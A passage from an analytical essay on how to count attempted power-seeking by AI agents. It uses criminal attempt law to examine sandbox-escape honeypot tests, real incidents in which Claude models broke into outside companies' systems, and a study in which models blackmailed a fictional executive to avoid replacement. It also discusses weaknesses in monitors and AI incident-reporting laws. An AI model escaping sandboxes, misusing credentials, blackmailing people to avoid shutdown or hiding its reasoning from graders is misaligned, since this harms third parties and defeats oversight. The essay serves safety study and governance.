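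The search at 10:07 isn't unequivocal, because any competent administrator might do the same on finding a server out of reach. The script at 10:11 is unequivocal, because nobody needs an account in a former employee's name to report on disk use. If the script had created an ordinary account in the agent's own name, nothing before 10:19 would pass the test, and the action at 10:19 might not either.

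The substantial-step test can place the start of the attempt at 10:07 because the Code allows the search to be interpreted in light of the written plan, which makes it look like reconnoitring. Without the agent's written reasoning, the search no longer strongly corroborates its purpose, and the attempt begins with the script, which resembles the Code's specially designed tools. This reliance on written reasoning is a weakness when the suspect is a language model, since its written reasoning is incomplete. If two agents ran identical commands, the test could date the attempt four minutes later for the one that wrote less.

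Suppose a developer runs this agent 1,000 times. The agent writes the plan and makes the search in 200 runs, goes on to write the script in 40 of those, copies the key in 30, and sends the final command in 20. The developer could reasonably report 200, 40, 30 or 20 attempts, depending on which legal test it applied.

### What does not carry over from the law

Courts draw the line to decide when the state may punish somebody. Drawing it late spares people who would have changed their minds and people whose behaviour merely looked odd. The Code draws it earlier, on the premise that a person who takes purposeful steps towards a crime is dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if the crime is still some way off. That premise doesn't explain all of attempt law. According to the official commentary in Hawaii State Legislature's *PART I. CRIMINAL ATTEMPT*, the dangerousness of the conduct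 would support the result in many cases but not in others.

A monitor, whether a person or a program that watches agents, has less reason to wait. Pausing an agent to read its log causes some delay, whereas a criminal charge can lead to prison. The monitor can also often read the agent's planning directly, which the police can seldom do with a suspect. And it has less time to act. The invented agent took twelve minutes from search to final command, and a real one might take seconds, so an alarm triggered only by the last act would usually come too late to stop anything.

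One part of the law transfers well. According to the textbook's *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, courts accept earlier acts as attempts when the crime is more serious or there is clear proof of intent, and most states rarely rely on one test alone. A developer could likewise set an alarm on any search near its models' weights (the files that make up a trained model) and ignore the same search in a throwaway sandbox.

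### How far agents went in Anthropic's Siren test

Anthropic has measured how many agents that look beyond their limits go on to do something worse. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something outside that would help finish the task. This is a honeypot test, which offers an agent a tempting but harmless chance to break its limits.

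They built 26 of these sandboxes. Each had an easily found configuration error or publicly known vulnerability, so the results would depend on whether a model chose to leave, not on its skill at breaking out. The tasks were ordinary system administration, and some were impossible to finish from inside. The bait was an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. Accompanying texts urged the model to search thoroughly, stressed the stakes or added urgency. AI judges rejected any wording that permitted leaving. Each sandbox sat inside a second one with no outside connection. Six Claude models went through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

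Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes the three measures. A model "reached outside" if it looked at or tried to access something beyond the sandbox. It "used" the bait if it did something with what it found. "Misaligned use" means using the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows, and this measure worries Anthropic most.

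The four newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. Clubic puts their rate of misaligned use at 0.6 to 1.6 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. In a typical case of misaligned use, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, convinced that its task allowed this.

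Some news reports confused these measures. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* gave 0.6 to 1.6 percent as the rate at which the newer models left the sandbox, and concluded that the misalignment problem was practically gone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) used the same figures for how often models fell for the trap, although it also printed Anthropic's announcement with the higher range. The newer models reached outside the sandbox at least 13 times as often as they misused what they found there. A reader who mistakes the low figures for the rate of escape attempts will think the models were far more obedient than they were.

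Neither figure counts attempts in the legal sense. "Reached outside" includes both a model that glanced at a list of files and one that broke through a barrier, so it covers everything from preparation to well past the start of an attempt. Misaligned use comes after the last act, at least if the aim was to use the credential. The number of attempts is presumably somewhere between the two.

Anthropic's standard for misaligned use also differs from the Code's standard for criminal purpose. The Code judges people largely on the circumstances as they believed them to be, so a sincere belief in permission could mean there was no criminal purpose. Anthropic asks what a reasonable reading allows, so its standard includes agents that sincerely but unreasonably thought they had permission. Including them makes sense for predicting damage, because an intruder's sincerity doesn't make a server any safer,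 but it makes the standard too broad as a measure of defiance.

### Whether looking outside was defiance or misunderstanding

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also ran the scenarios after adding a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions. The rules prohibited, among other things, reading the host machine's files outside the workspace, using credentials unrelated to the task, and sending data to unapproved destinations. Models were to stop and tell someone if a task needed access they lacked. With these additions, the models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often. The newer models did so in about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter.

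For the newer models, this is good evidence that most of the looking outside was not defiance. A model determined to get out would probably have ignored a paragraph of text. Giving the models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox also reduced reaching outside, but by less (7 to 33 percentage points). Some of them seem to have gone outside partly because they had no other way to deal with an obstacle.

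The drop in Siren once the rules were in place doesn't show that the models had misunderstood. Some may have read "search thoroughly" as covering the host machine, while others may have recognised the boundary and treated the lack of a rule as permission. The cases that remain with the rules in place are stronger evidence, because it is hard to explain as confusion an agent reading the host's files just after being told not to. On that evidence, Mythos 5 had a real problem with respecting limits, and the newer models had a much smaller one.

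Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, makes all of these figures harder to interpret. The four newer models raised the possibility of a test in their written reasoning in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest. The two older models did so in 29 and 36 percent. The models that suspected a test more often also showed less misuse, but Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion made them careful or whether training produced both traits.

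A rough calculation limits how much voiced suspicion could explain. Sonnet 5.5 voiced no suspicion in 33 percent of scenarios. If all its misaligned use happened in those scenarios, and its overall rate were 1.6 percent, the highest for any newer model, then its rate when it voiced no suspicion would be 1.6 ÷ 0.33, or just under 5 percent. That is still well below 12.7 percent. The calculation fails if models often suspect a test without writing it down. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Anthropic declined to publish full results from an older set of temptation tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model voiced suspicion so often that the company assumed it was also suspicious when it voiced none.

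A model that suspects a test might even break limits more often. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), a Russian news report, relays O'Rahilly's comment that in other Anthropic experiments Claude seemed to respect limits better when it believed the situation was real. If so, Siren overstates the problem. Either way, Anthropic warns that the rates don't estimate how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use, because it built the scenarios to be tempting.

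### Whether to count preparation

Preparatory steps are worth counting mainly because they come early, when someone can still act on them. They are also far more common than completed misuse, and chance affects larger counts proportionally less. In 1,700 scenarios, a misuse rate of 1 percent gives 17 cases, which chance would typically change by about 4, or roughly a quarter. A 25 percent rate of reaching outside gives 425 cases, which chance would typically change by about 18, or 4 percent. A developer comparing two models would therefore see a real difference much sooner in the larger count.

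That only helps if the common event's rate changes in proportion to the rare one's, and in Siren it did not. Between Mythos 5 and the newer models, misaligned use fell at least sixteenfold. Reaching outside fell less than fivefold, because it was still at 21 percent or more and can't have started above 100 percent. Anyone who used reaching outside as a stand-in for misaligned use would have missed most of the improvement.

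The stronger objection is that the same steps can serve innocent purposes. Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. Hacking tests encourage models to probe their surroundings, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that these tests create pressure to do so persistently and creatively. An agent investigating why a file is missing starts the same way as one trying to find a way out.

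Most alarms set off by an early step can therefore be false. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs are heading for a real attempt. All 20 begin by searching the sandbox's settings, but so do 5 percent of the other 9,980, for ordinary reasons. An alarm on searching would go off 519 times, and about one in 26 of those alarms would be correct. Suppose all 20 then copy a key, and only 0.1 percent of the others do. An alarm on copying would go off about 30 times and be correct about two-thirds of the time, but by then the agent would have the key. Someone who has to answer 519 alarms will probably stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93 percent of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention to each the more they saw.

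Discouraging agents from preparatory steps can also make them less useful. When Anthropic combined the rules, the reporting tools and a filter that checks each command before it runs, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5. But two models completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks they could have finished without leaving the sandbox.

Monitors and counts therefore need different starting points. A monitor should start early where the stakes are high, even though this causes false alarms, preferably with a program to sort the alarms before a person sees them. A count of attempts should start at the first act the agent had no permission to perform, if the act was meant to gain power, and should list preparatory steps separately with the stage each one reached. In the invented log, that point is 10:15, when the agent opens the host's folder.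 Investigators can usually find such an act in the records without relying on what the agent wrote about its plans, and an agent with clear rules will rarely commit one by accident.

This rule doesn't work for an agent that pursues power only through permitted actions. An agent with permission to send email could spend weeks persuading an administrator to give it wider access without crossing a boundary. The substantial-step test suits that case better. The attempt would begin with the first message that makes little sense except as part of the effort to gain access, and investigators would have to argue about which message that was.

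## Abandoned plans and attempts that could not have succeeded

People who agree to count attempts from the first unauthorised act still disagree about whether to count an agent that commits such an act and then abandons its plan. They also disagree about an agent that carries out its whole plan when what it was seeking was never there.

### Four reasons for stopping

In the invented log, an agent assigned to write a report on disk use copied an administrator's key and logged in to a server. Suppose it then logs out without creating the account it had planned. It may have decided that using a former employee's name for the account was wrong. It may have noticed that nobody had given it access to the server and stopped for that reason. It may have seen that new accounts trigger an alert and expected the security team to catch it. Or it may have seen this and decided to wait until the team goes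 home at six.

The log would look the same each time, but criminal law treats the cases differently. The Model Penal Code gives a defence to someone who abandons an attempt, if the renunciation is voluntary and complete. It isn't voluntary if the person stops because something new makes the crime harder or detection more likely, and it isn't complete if they are only waiting for a better moment or switching to a similar victim. The defence therefore excludes the agent that fears the alert and the agent that waits for six o'clock. English law doesn't recognise this defence, though a change of heart can reduce the sentence.

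The agent that respects the limit on its access is hard to classify. It renounced an attempt if it knew from the start that it lacked permission and later decided to respect that. But if it discovered the limit only along the way, it had no improper purpose to renounce and was correcting a mistake.

Even under the Code, renunciation is a defence to an attempt that took place. Lawmakers offer it partly to give people a reason to stop, and partly because someone who stops voluntarily is probably less dangerous. Neither reason changes what the agent did on the server before it logged out, so a count of attempts should include that attempt, with a note of why the agent stopped if anyone can find out.

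An agent's reason for stopping a power grab matters a great deal for predicting what it will do next. If it stopped because it feared setting off an alert, we learn that the alert works but very little about the agent, which will probably go further on a server without one. An agent that is waiting for a better chance is worse, because it still has its aim and has shown some understanding of its guards, so its attempt is unfinished rather than abandoned. An agent that stops at limits on its authority is fairly predictable, but only where somebody has set a limit and the agent notices it. A judgement that the act is wrong also applies where nobody has written a rule, but it is less dependable than it sounds, since the agent may judge differently when the stakes seem higher.

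Testers can separate these reasons by changing one circumstance at a time. Suppose agents reach the server in 60 of 1,000 runs, and 40 of them log out while 20 create the account. The testers then remove the alert and repeat the exercise. This time 60 reach the server and 50 create the account, so the alert explains about 30 of the 40 withdrawals. If only 20 had created the account again, the alert would explain none of them, and the testers could vary the agent's permissions next.

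### A model that stopped at a real company

Anthropic has run tests of this kind on real transcripts. In its September 2026 alignment assessment, it examined the four break-ins by Claude models during hacking exercises. Anthropic had explained in July that in each exercise, the model could choose how to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions wrongly described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access.

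Only one of the four models stopped its attack on its own. It was an unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it, the model found the public internet. The model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then mistook neighbouring machines for the targets of other competitors, attacked several and got into one. A few hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

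The model appeared to have recognised a limit on its authority. But when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, allowing up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, but did so every time Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. The model would respect the limit once it accepted that the company was real, but it seldom accepted this.

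How reassuring this is depends on whether the model's decisions to stop or continue are independent of one another, which Anthropic couldn't establish. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the chance of stopping would be about 43 percent within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and about 94 percent within 500. But if the decisions are closely correlated, a model that carries on at first may carry on indefinitely.

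Some of the persistence occurred because the model had no way to quit. When Anthropic added instructions for ending a broken task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target. In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. Unable to quit, it explored further and broke into a third party's machine. An investigator has to record whether an agent tried to give up the task or the attempt to gain access, since these are different.

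### Why written reasons are weak evidence

Most investigators can't replay a transcript hundreds of times, so they will read what the agent wrote when it stopped. An agent trained to explain itself in ethical terms may give an ethical explanation whatever made it stop, and may omit the real reason. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from a grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad. In the report it published with Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that the model doesn't always put its awareness of being tested into words. An agent that stops because it suspects a test can therefore leave a transcript in which it seems to have simply changed its mind.

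The supposed audience can also affect a model's answers. When Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5's transcript to ask about possible real-world harm, the model acknowledged some in 13 percent of answers. That rose to 27 percent when Anthropic promised that operators wouldn't read the answer. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large, but a model's stated reasons for stopping could also depend on who is expected to read them.

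Even a plain statement of intent predicts little about what a model will do. Anthropic asked the research model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said it would not in 225 answers, but it continued anyway in 210 of those cases, usually after arguing that its targets were simulated.

A model's written reasoning can mislead readers about what affects its decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In reruns of key moments, it questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5 percent of the time, yet prohibitions changed what it did. It acted against the company's site in about 69 percent of unmodified reruns, and in about 67 percent when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. The rate fell to about 23 percent when the site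 displayed a notice forbidding access, and in nearly all of those cases the model read material without altering anything. The rate fell to zero when the instructions included an explicit ban.

### Plans that the agent never carried out

An agent may write out a plan and never act on it. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which models independently and intentionally choose harmful actions. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was handling a fictional company's email when it learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and that he was having an affair. It listed five options with their pros and cons: accepting the shutdown, threatening the executive, telling his wife, telling all the employees, and proposing a conversation. It chose the threat. If it had chosen the conversation, the same list would have shown a model considering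 a threat and rejecting it.

One reason to count such lists anyway is that they show the model had noticed its leverage and knew how to use it. A model that considers threats in every run is also presumably closer to making one than a model that never thinks of them. But a well-behaved system may also need to consider a harmful option to reject it. Suppose one model writes down the threat in 40 of 100 runs and sends it in 2, while another writes it down in 10 and sends it in 8. Counting plans would make the first model look four times as bad, though the second sends four times as many threats. A developer who penalised written plans might also teach its models to leave them out, and so lose the warning without preventing the threats.

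An option that the agent only considered shouldn't count, even as preparation. A plan that the agent settled on and later dropped should have its own entry, separate from the count of attempts. That entry should list the reason for stopping as unknown unless someone has tested it.

Plans that other agents can read need different treatment. An agent that posts a plan on a shared message board has taken at least a preparatory step, even if it does nothing more, because the others can act on the plan. Similarly, one of AISI's agents left instructions that later agents used. Criminal law makes a comparable exception for conspiracy by punishing an agreement to commit a crime before anyone attempts it.

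### Trying for something that was never there

A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket can't steal anything, but courts still convict pickpockets of attempted theft in such cases. Lawyers call this factual impossibility, meaning that the crime fails only because the facts aren't as the person believed. Legal impossibility is supposed to be different because the act, even if completed, wouldn't meet the law's definition of the crime. In 1906 New York's highest court cleared a man who had tried to buy cloth he believed was stolen, because the cloth had been returned to its owner and was no longer legally stolen. But one could equally call his error a mistake of fact about the cloth. He would be guilty under the Model Penal Code, which goes by what the person believed.

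One kind of legal impossibility is still a defence to a charge of attempt. Someone who does something legal in the belief that it is a crime has not attempted a crime. Likewise, an agent that opens a folder it wrongly believes its operators have put off limits has not made an unauthorised attempt, though its willingness to ignore a supposed limit is worth noting separately.

Judging attempts by belief settles most questions about honeypot tests such as Siren. If a tester plants a fake credential and an agent takes it to get into a server, the agent has attempted to gain access, although the credential opens nothing. Suspicion complicates this less than one might expect. For the earlier agent with a data analysis to finish, taking a working credential was worth 8. Taking a useless one would be worth 1, because the agent would pay the cost and be no likelier to finish. If *p* is the agent's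 own estimate of the chance that the credential is real, taking it is worth

8*p* + (1 − *p*) = 7*p* + 1

and leaving it is worth 2. The agent takes it whenever *p* is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. An agent that thinks the credential is probably fake may therefore still take it to get access, and that is still an attempt. An agent certain that the credential is fake has no such reason, so if it takes the credential anyway it must have some other aim, such as doing what it thinks the testers want.

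The Code also lets courts reduce or dismiss a charge when the method was so hopeless that neither the conduct nor the person is dangerous. The textbook example is trying to kill somebody with a voodoo doll. A comparable case would be a weak model entering administrator commands it made up. That attempt belongs in a count of power-seeking, with a note that it posed no danger on that occasion.

No attempt in the agentic misalignment study could have succeeded, because the company, the executive and the affair used for blackmail were all fictional. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, each in the role of an email agent called Alex. In the main blackmail experiment, the instructions told the model to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction and would replace the model that day with one that had opposing goals. Anthropic wrote the scenario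 so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent this. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of 100 samples each, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick in none until Anthropic made a small addition to the prompt. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted the scenarios to provoke two of its own models.

In the study's controls, no model resorted to blackmail when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. With the threat alone, Opus 4 blackmailed in 86 percent of samples, while GPT-4.1's rate fell to about zero. Avoiding replacement may have been reason enough for Opus 4, though Anthropic suspects mixed motives. GPT-4.1 apparently needed a goal to protect. In another experiment, the models faced no threat but could leak confidential blueprints to a rival company that shared their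 goals, and every model did so at least some of the time. Anthropic had made clear that leaking wouldn't increase the model's influence at its own company, so although these leaks were harmful and uninstructed, they weren't clear attempts to gain power.

Anthropic also told Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Anthropic's percentages imply that the model called the situation real in 107 of 500 samples and blackmailed the executive in 59 of them (55.1 percent). It called the situation an evaluation in 324 samples and blackmailed him in 21 (6.5 percent). A count of realised outcomes would include none of these 80 cases. Judged by the model's stated belief, the 59 were attempts. The 21 are doubtful, because a model that sincerely thinks the executive is fictional isn't trying to coerce anybody, and its written reasoning can't establish that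 it was sincere.

### Real access in a supposed simulation

The same rule has an uncomfortable consequence when an agent wrongly believes its action is harmless. An actor who fires what he believes is a prop gun and kills a colleague hasn't attempted to kill anyone, although a court may convict him of a lesser crime if he was careless. Similarly, an agent that mistakes the internet for a simulation can break into a real company without attempting to. The four Claude incidents involve different forms of this problem.

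| Model | What it appeared to believe | What it did | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Research model | The internet was a replica, and nearby machines were other competitors' targets | Broke into a neighbouring system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company |
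| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | The machines belonged to the exercise | Took administrator access and read one person's private information | It reached its limit on text |

An outcome-based definition with a low threshold includes all four cases, since each model gained real access. An attempt-based definition that relies on the agent's beliefs may exclude all four. Outcome-based definitions tend to miss cases elsewhere, but here they include more.

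A belief shouldn't excuse an agent just because the agent wrote it down, or an agent could avoid ever being counted by calling its surroundings a simulation. The belief should excuse the agent only if the agent would have acted differently had it believed otherwise. The research model meets this condition, because it always stopped when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. Opus 4.7 meets it for its belief about authorisation, though it never checked whether it was authorised. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it to attack a real company, it conceded every time that nobody had.

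Mythos 5 is harder to excuse. It reached the internet early in a session of nearly 1,900 actions and soon decided to publish its package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. It wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then said it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations*, the model's evidence included system dates in 2026, which were correct. Anthropic later showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1 percent that way.

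When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead about as often, in roughly 45 percent of reruns. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

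The Model Penal Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless the person actually believes otherwise. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 percent when Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. If those figures were sincere, the model didn't know that it was attacking a real system, though it was still reckless. Anthropic found that some of the model's answers contradicted each other, and tools for reading its internal activity showed weak signs of doubts it hadn't voiced. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

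In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by the end of August it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It reports no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. As with the Hugging Face agents, pursuing a task doesn't rule out seeking power as a means to it. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could set up the email account it needed to register on PyPI.

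All of this is a developer's assessment of its own models, and it relied heavily on AI graders. It is harsher than the July account, which counts in its favour, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Two METR publications from that autumn are not part of that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. METR's November report is about how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*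 notes that it is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the research model and the two Opus models are best recorded as having gained access recklessly, mistakenly believing that the exercise allowed it. For Mythos 5, "aim not established" is the safer entry, because nobody has shown whether the model believed its own account of where it was.

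## What laws and incident registers count

A developer that has decided whether an event was an attempted power grab may have to classify it again under a law or an incident register's rules. These rarely mention power-seeking. Most classify events by whether someone was harmed, and a few by whether the AI broke its operator's controls, so an event can be reportable under one set of rules but not another.

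### The American guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies were NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps protect the country's computer networks and infrastructure. MeriTalk explains that the guidance uses "SI", short for super intelligence, because that is the Trump administration's name for AI.

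NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those policies, controls or measures to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The action can take place in development, testing or ordinary use and need not affect anyone outside. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

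A near miss in this sense is an event one step short of a loss of control. Safety engineers use the term for an event one step short of harm, as do Wei and Heim (2026) in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. If an agent creates an administrator account for itself and never uses it, that is a control incident under the guidance but only a near miss by Wei and Heim's definition. Near-miss figures from two registers may therefore cover quite different events.

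The federal definition doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to achieve. All four Claude break-ins would qualify, regardless of where the models believed they were. Conduct that has little to do with power, such as an unauthorised payment or message, would also qualify. A developer that wants to count attempts to gain power can start from its list of control incidents, but it also has to determine what the agent was trying to achieve in each one.

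### Why the guidance excludes prompt injection

The agencies call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. They therefore treat conduct as instructed if it was caused by prompt injection or by a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into the model. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. According to a law firm's summary in National Law Review, the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

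This exclusion is right for a count of power-seeking, because a hijacked agent is carrying out the attacker's aim, and including it would mix evidence about models with evidence about criminals. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by the co-founder of a security company, calls the exclusion a blind spot. It is one for a company whose servers an agent has entered, since the damage is the same whoever gave the order, but that company can still report an ordinary cybersecurity incident. NIST is also considering separate guidance on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk, though it has set no deadlines.

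Two kinds of case remain difficult. In the first, an injected instruction tells an agent to copy one file, and the agent also takes an administrator's key that the instruction didn't mention. Taking the key should still count as uninstructed. In the second, agents direct each other, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. The definition doesn't settle whether another agent can be an "adversarial source". If it can, every agent that followed an assignment was instructed, and perhaps only the first few in the group were not. Investigators would do better to treat the group as the agent in such a case, because otherwise the blame could be divided among so many agents that each bore hardly any.

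### Whether a blocked attempt is an incident

Suppose an agent is instructed to stay in its sandbox, and it tries to leave and fails. The sandbox worked, so the agent hasn't compromised it, but the agent has broken a policy, and the definition covers policies too. If breaking a policy compromises it, the blocked attempt is a control incident. If an agent compromises a measure only by defeating it, the attempt is a near-miss, provided it had a foreseeable chance of succeeding.

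The second reading seems better, because the first would exclude the most obvious cases from the near-miss category. Some blocked attempts would then fall under neither term. For example, a weak model that types made-up administrator commands poses no foreseeable risk.

Most real cases are easier to classify because the agent has usually got past at least one control before it fails. The GitHub maintainer refused the malicious code from AISI's agent, but by then the agent had left its exercise for the live internet. In the invented log, the server rejected the last command at 10:19, four minutes after the agent had opened the host's folder. Both are control incidents on either reading. A useful register entry would name both the control that failed and the one that stopped the agent.

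Honeypot tests fit the definition badly. An agent that takes a planted credential out of a deliberately weak sandbox has literally compromised a control during an evaluation, but the operator built the sandbox to see whether it would. The word "significant" might exclude such cases, but the agencies leave severity scores to future work and for now ask each organisation to set its own criteria.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

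California's SB 53 is binding. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act as passed, sets out the duties of frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. An event qualifies if it falls into any of four categories:

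1. Somebody or something gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place, subject to two further conditions.

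The first three categories are outcome-based, but the outcome they require is harm, not power. A model could escape control by copying its own weights to an outside server, and none of the three would apply unless somebody got hurt. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments added the condition of death or bodily injury to the first and third categories. The act's whistleblower chapter has its own version of the first category, in which loss of property is enough. That version helps determine which employees the chapter covers, but it doesn't widen what developers must report.

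The fourth category needs no injury, but its conditions are narrow. The model must deceive its own developer, so deceiving an open-source maintainer doesn't count. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must cause that harm by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

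The fourth category is unclear about whether the deception has to work, because "to subvert" can describe what the model was trying to do or what it managed to do. The first reading is more natural and would cover some failed attempts. A model caught forging a log entry to hide from its monitors may show as much about catastrophic risk as one that gets away with it.

SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, considers the omission a mistake. The act's wording suggests that the attack wasn't covered because nobody died or was injured and the company whose security failed was not the agents' developer.

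In August OpenAI asked for an amendment to California's AI safety laws. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Because it says "could", the proposal would cover failed attempts. But it protects only confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that took over a company's computers for their processing power.

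SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers comply by following a federal law or guidance document instead, if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. This provision could eventually matter more than an amendment, because a developer that chose this route would violate California law whenever it fell short of the federal standard. The October guidance is an obvious candidate, but it may not qualify because it is voluntary. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements the act to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

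New York's RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores, built on SB 53, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). As first passed in 2025, it covered a model acting on its own without a user's request if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which would have included some failed attempts. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's wording, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, so the two laws should mostly agree on what counts. Developers should still compare the versions in force clause by clause, because a small difference in the fourth category could determine whether a blocked attempt is reportable.

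### Europe, the OECD and the AI Incident Database

The EU's AI Act divides the duty to report serious incidents between two articles. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems report to national authorities, while providers of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office. (The framework is mistaken in adding that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports as of May 2026. Wei and Heim list China, California and South Korea as well.)

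The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An attempt counts only if it has one of these results. An agent that reads people's private files may breach an obligation that protects fundamental rights even if nobody suffers any loss.

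Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet their duties. The code treats near misses mainly as a reason for a developer to reconsider its own safety framework. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents to the authorities, though the reporting timetable also mentions serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights. A European regulator could therefore learn of an escape that hurt nobody, which California's first category would not cover.

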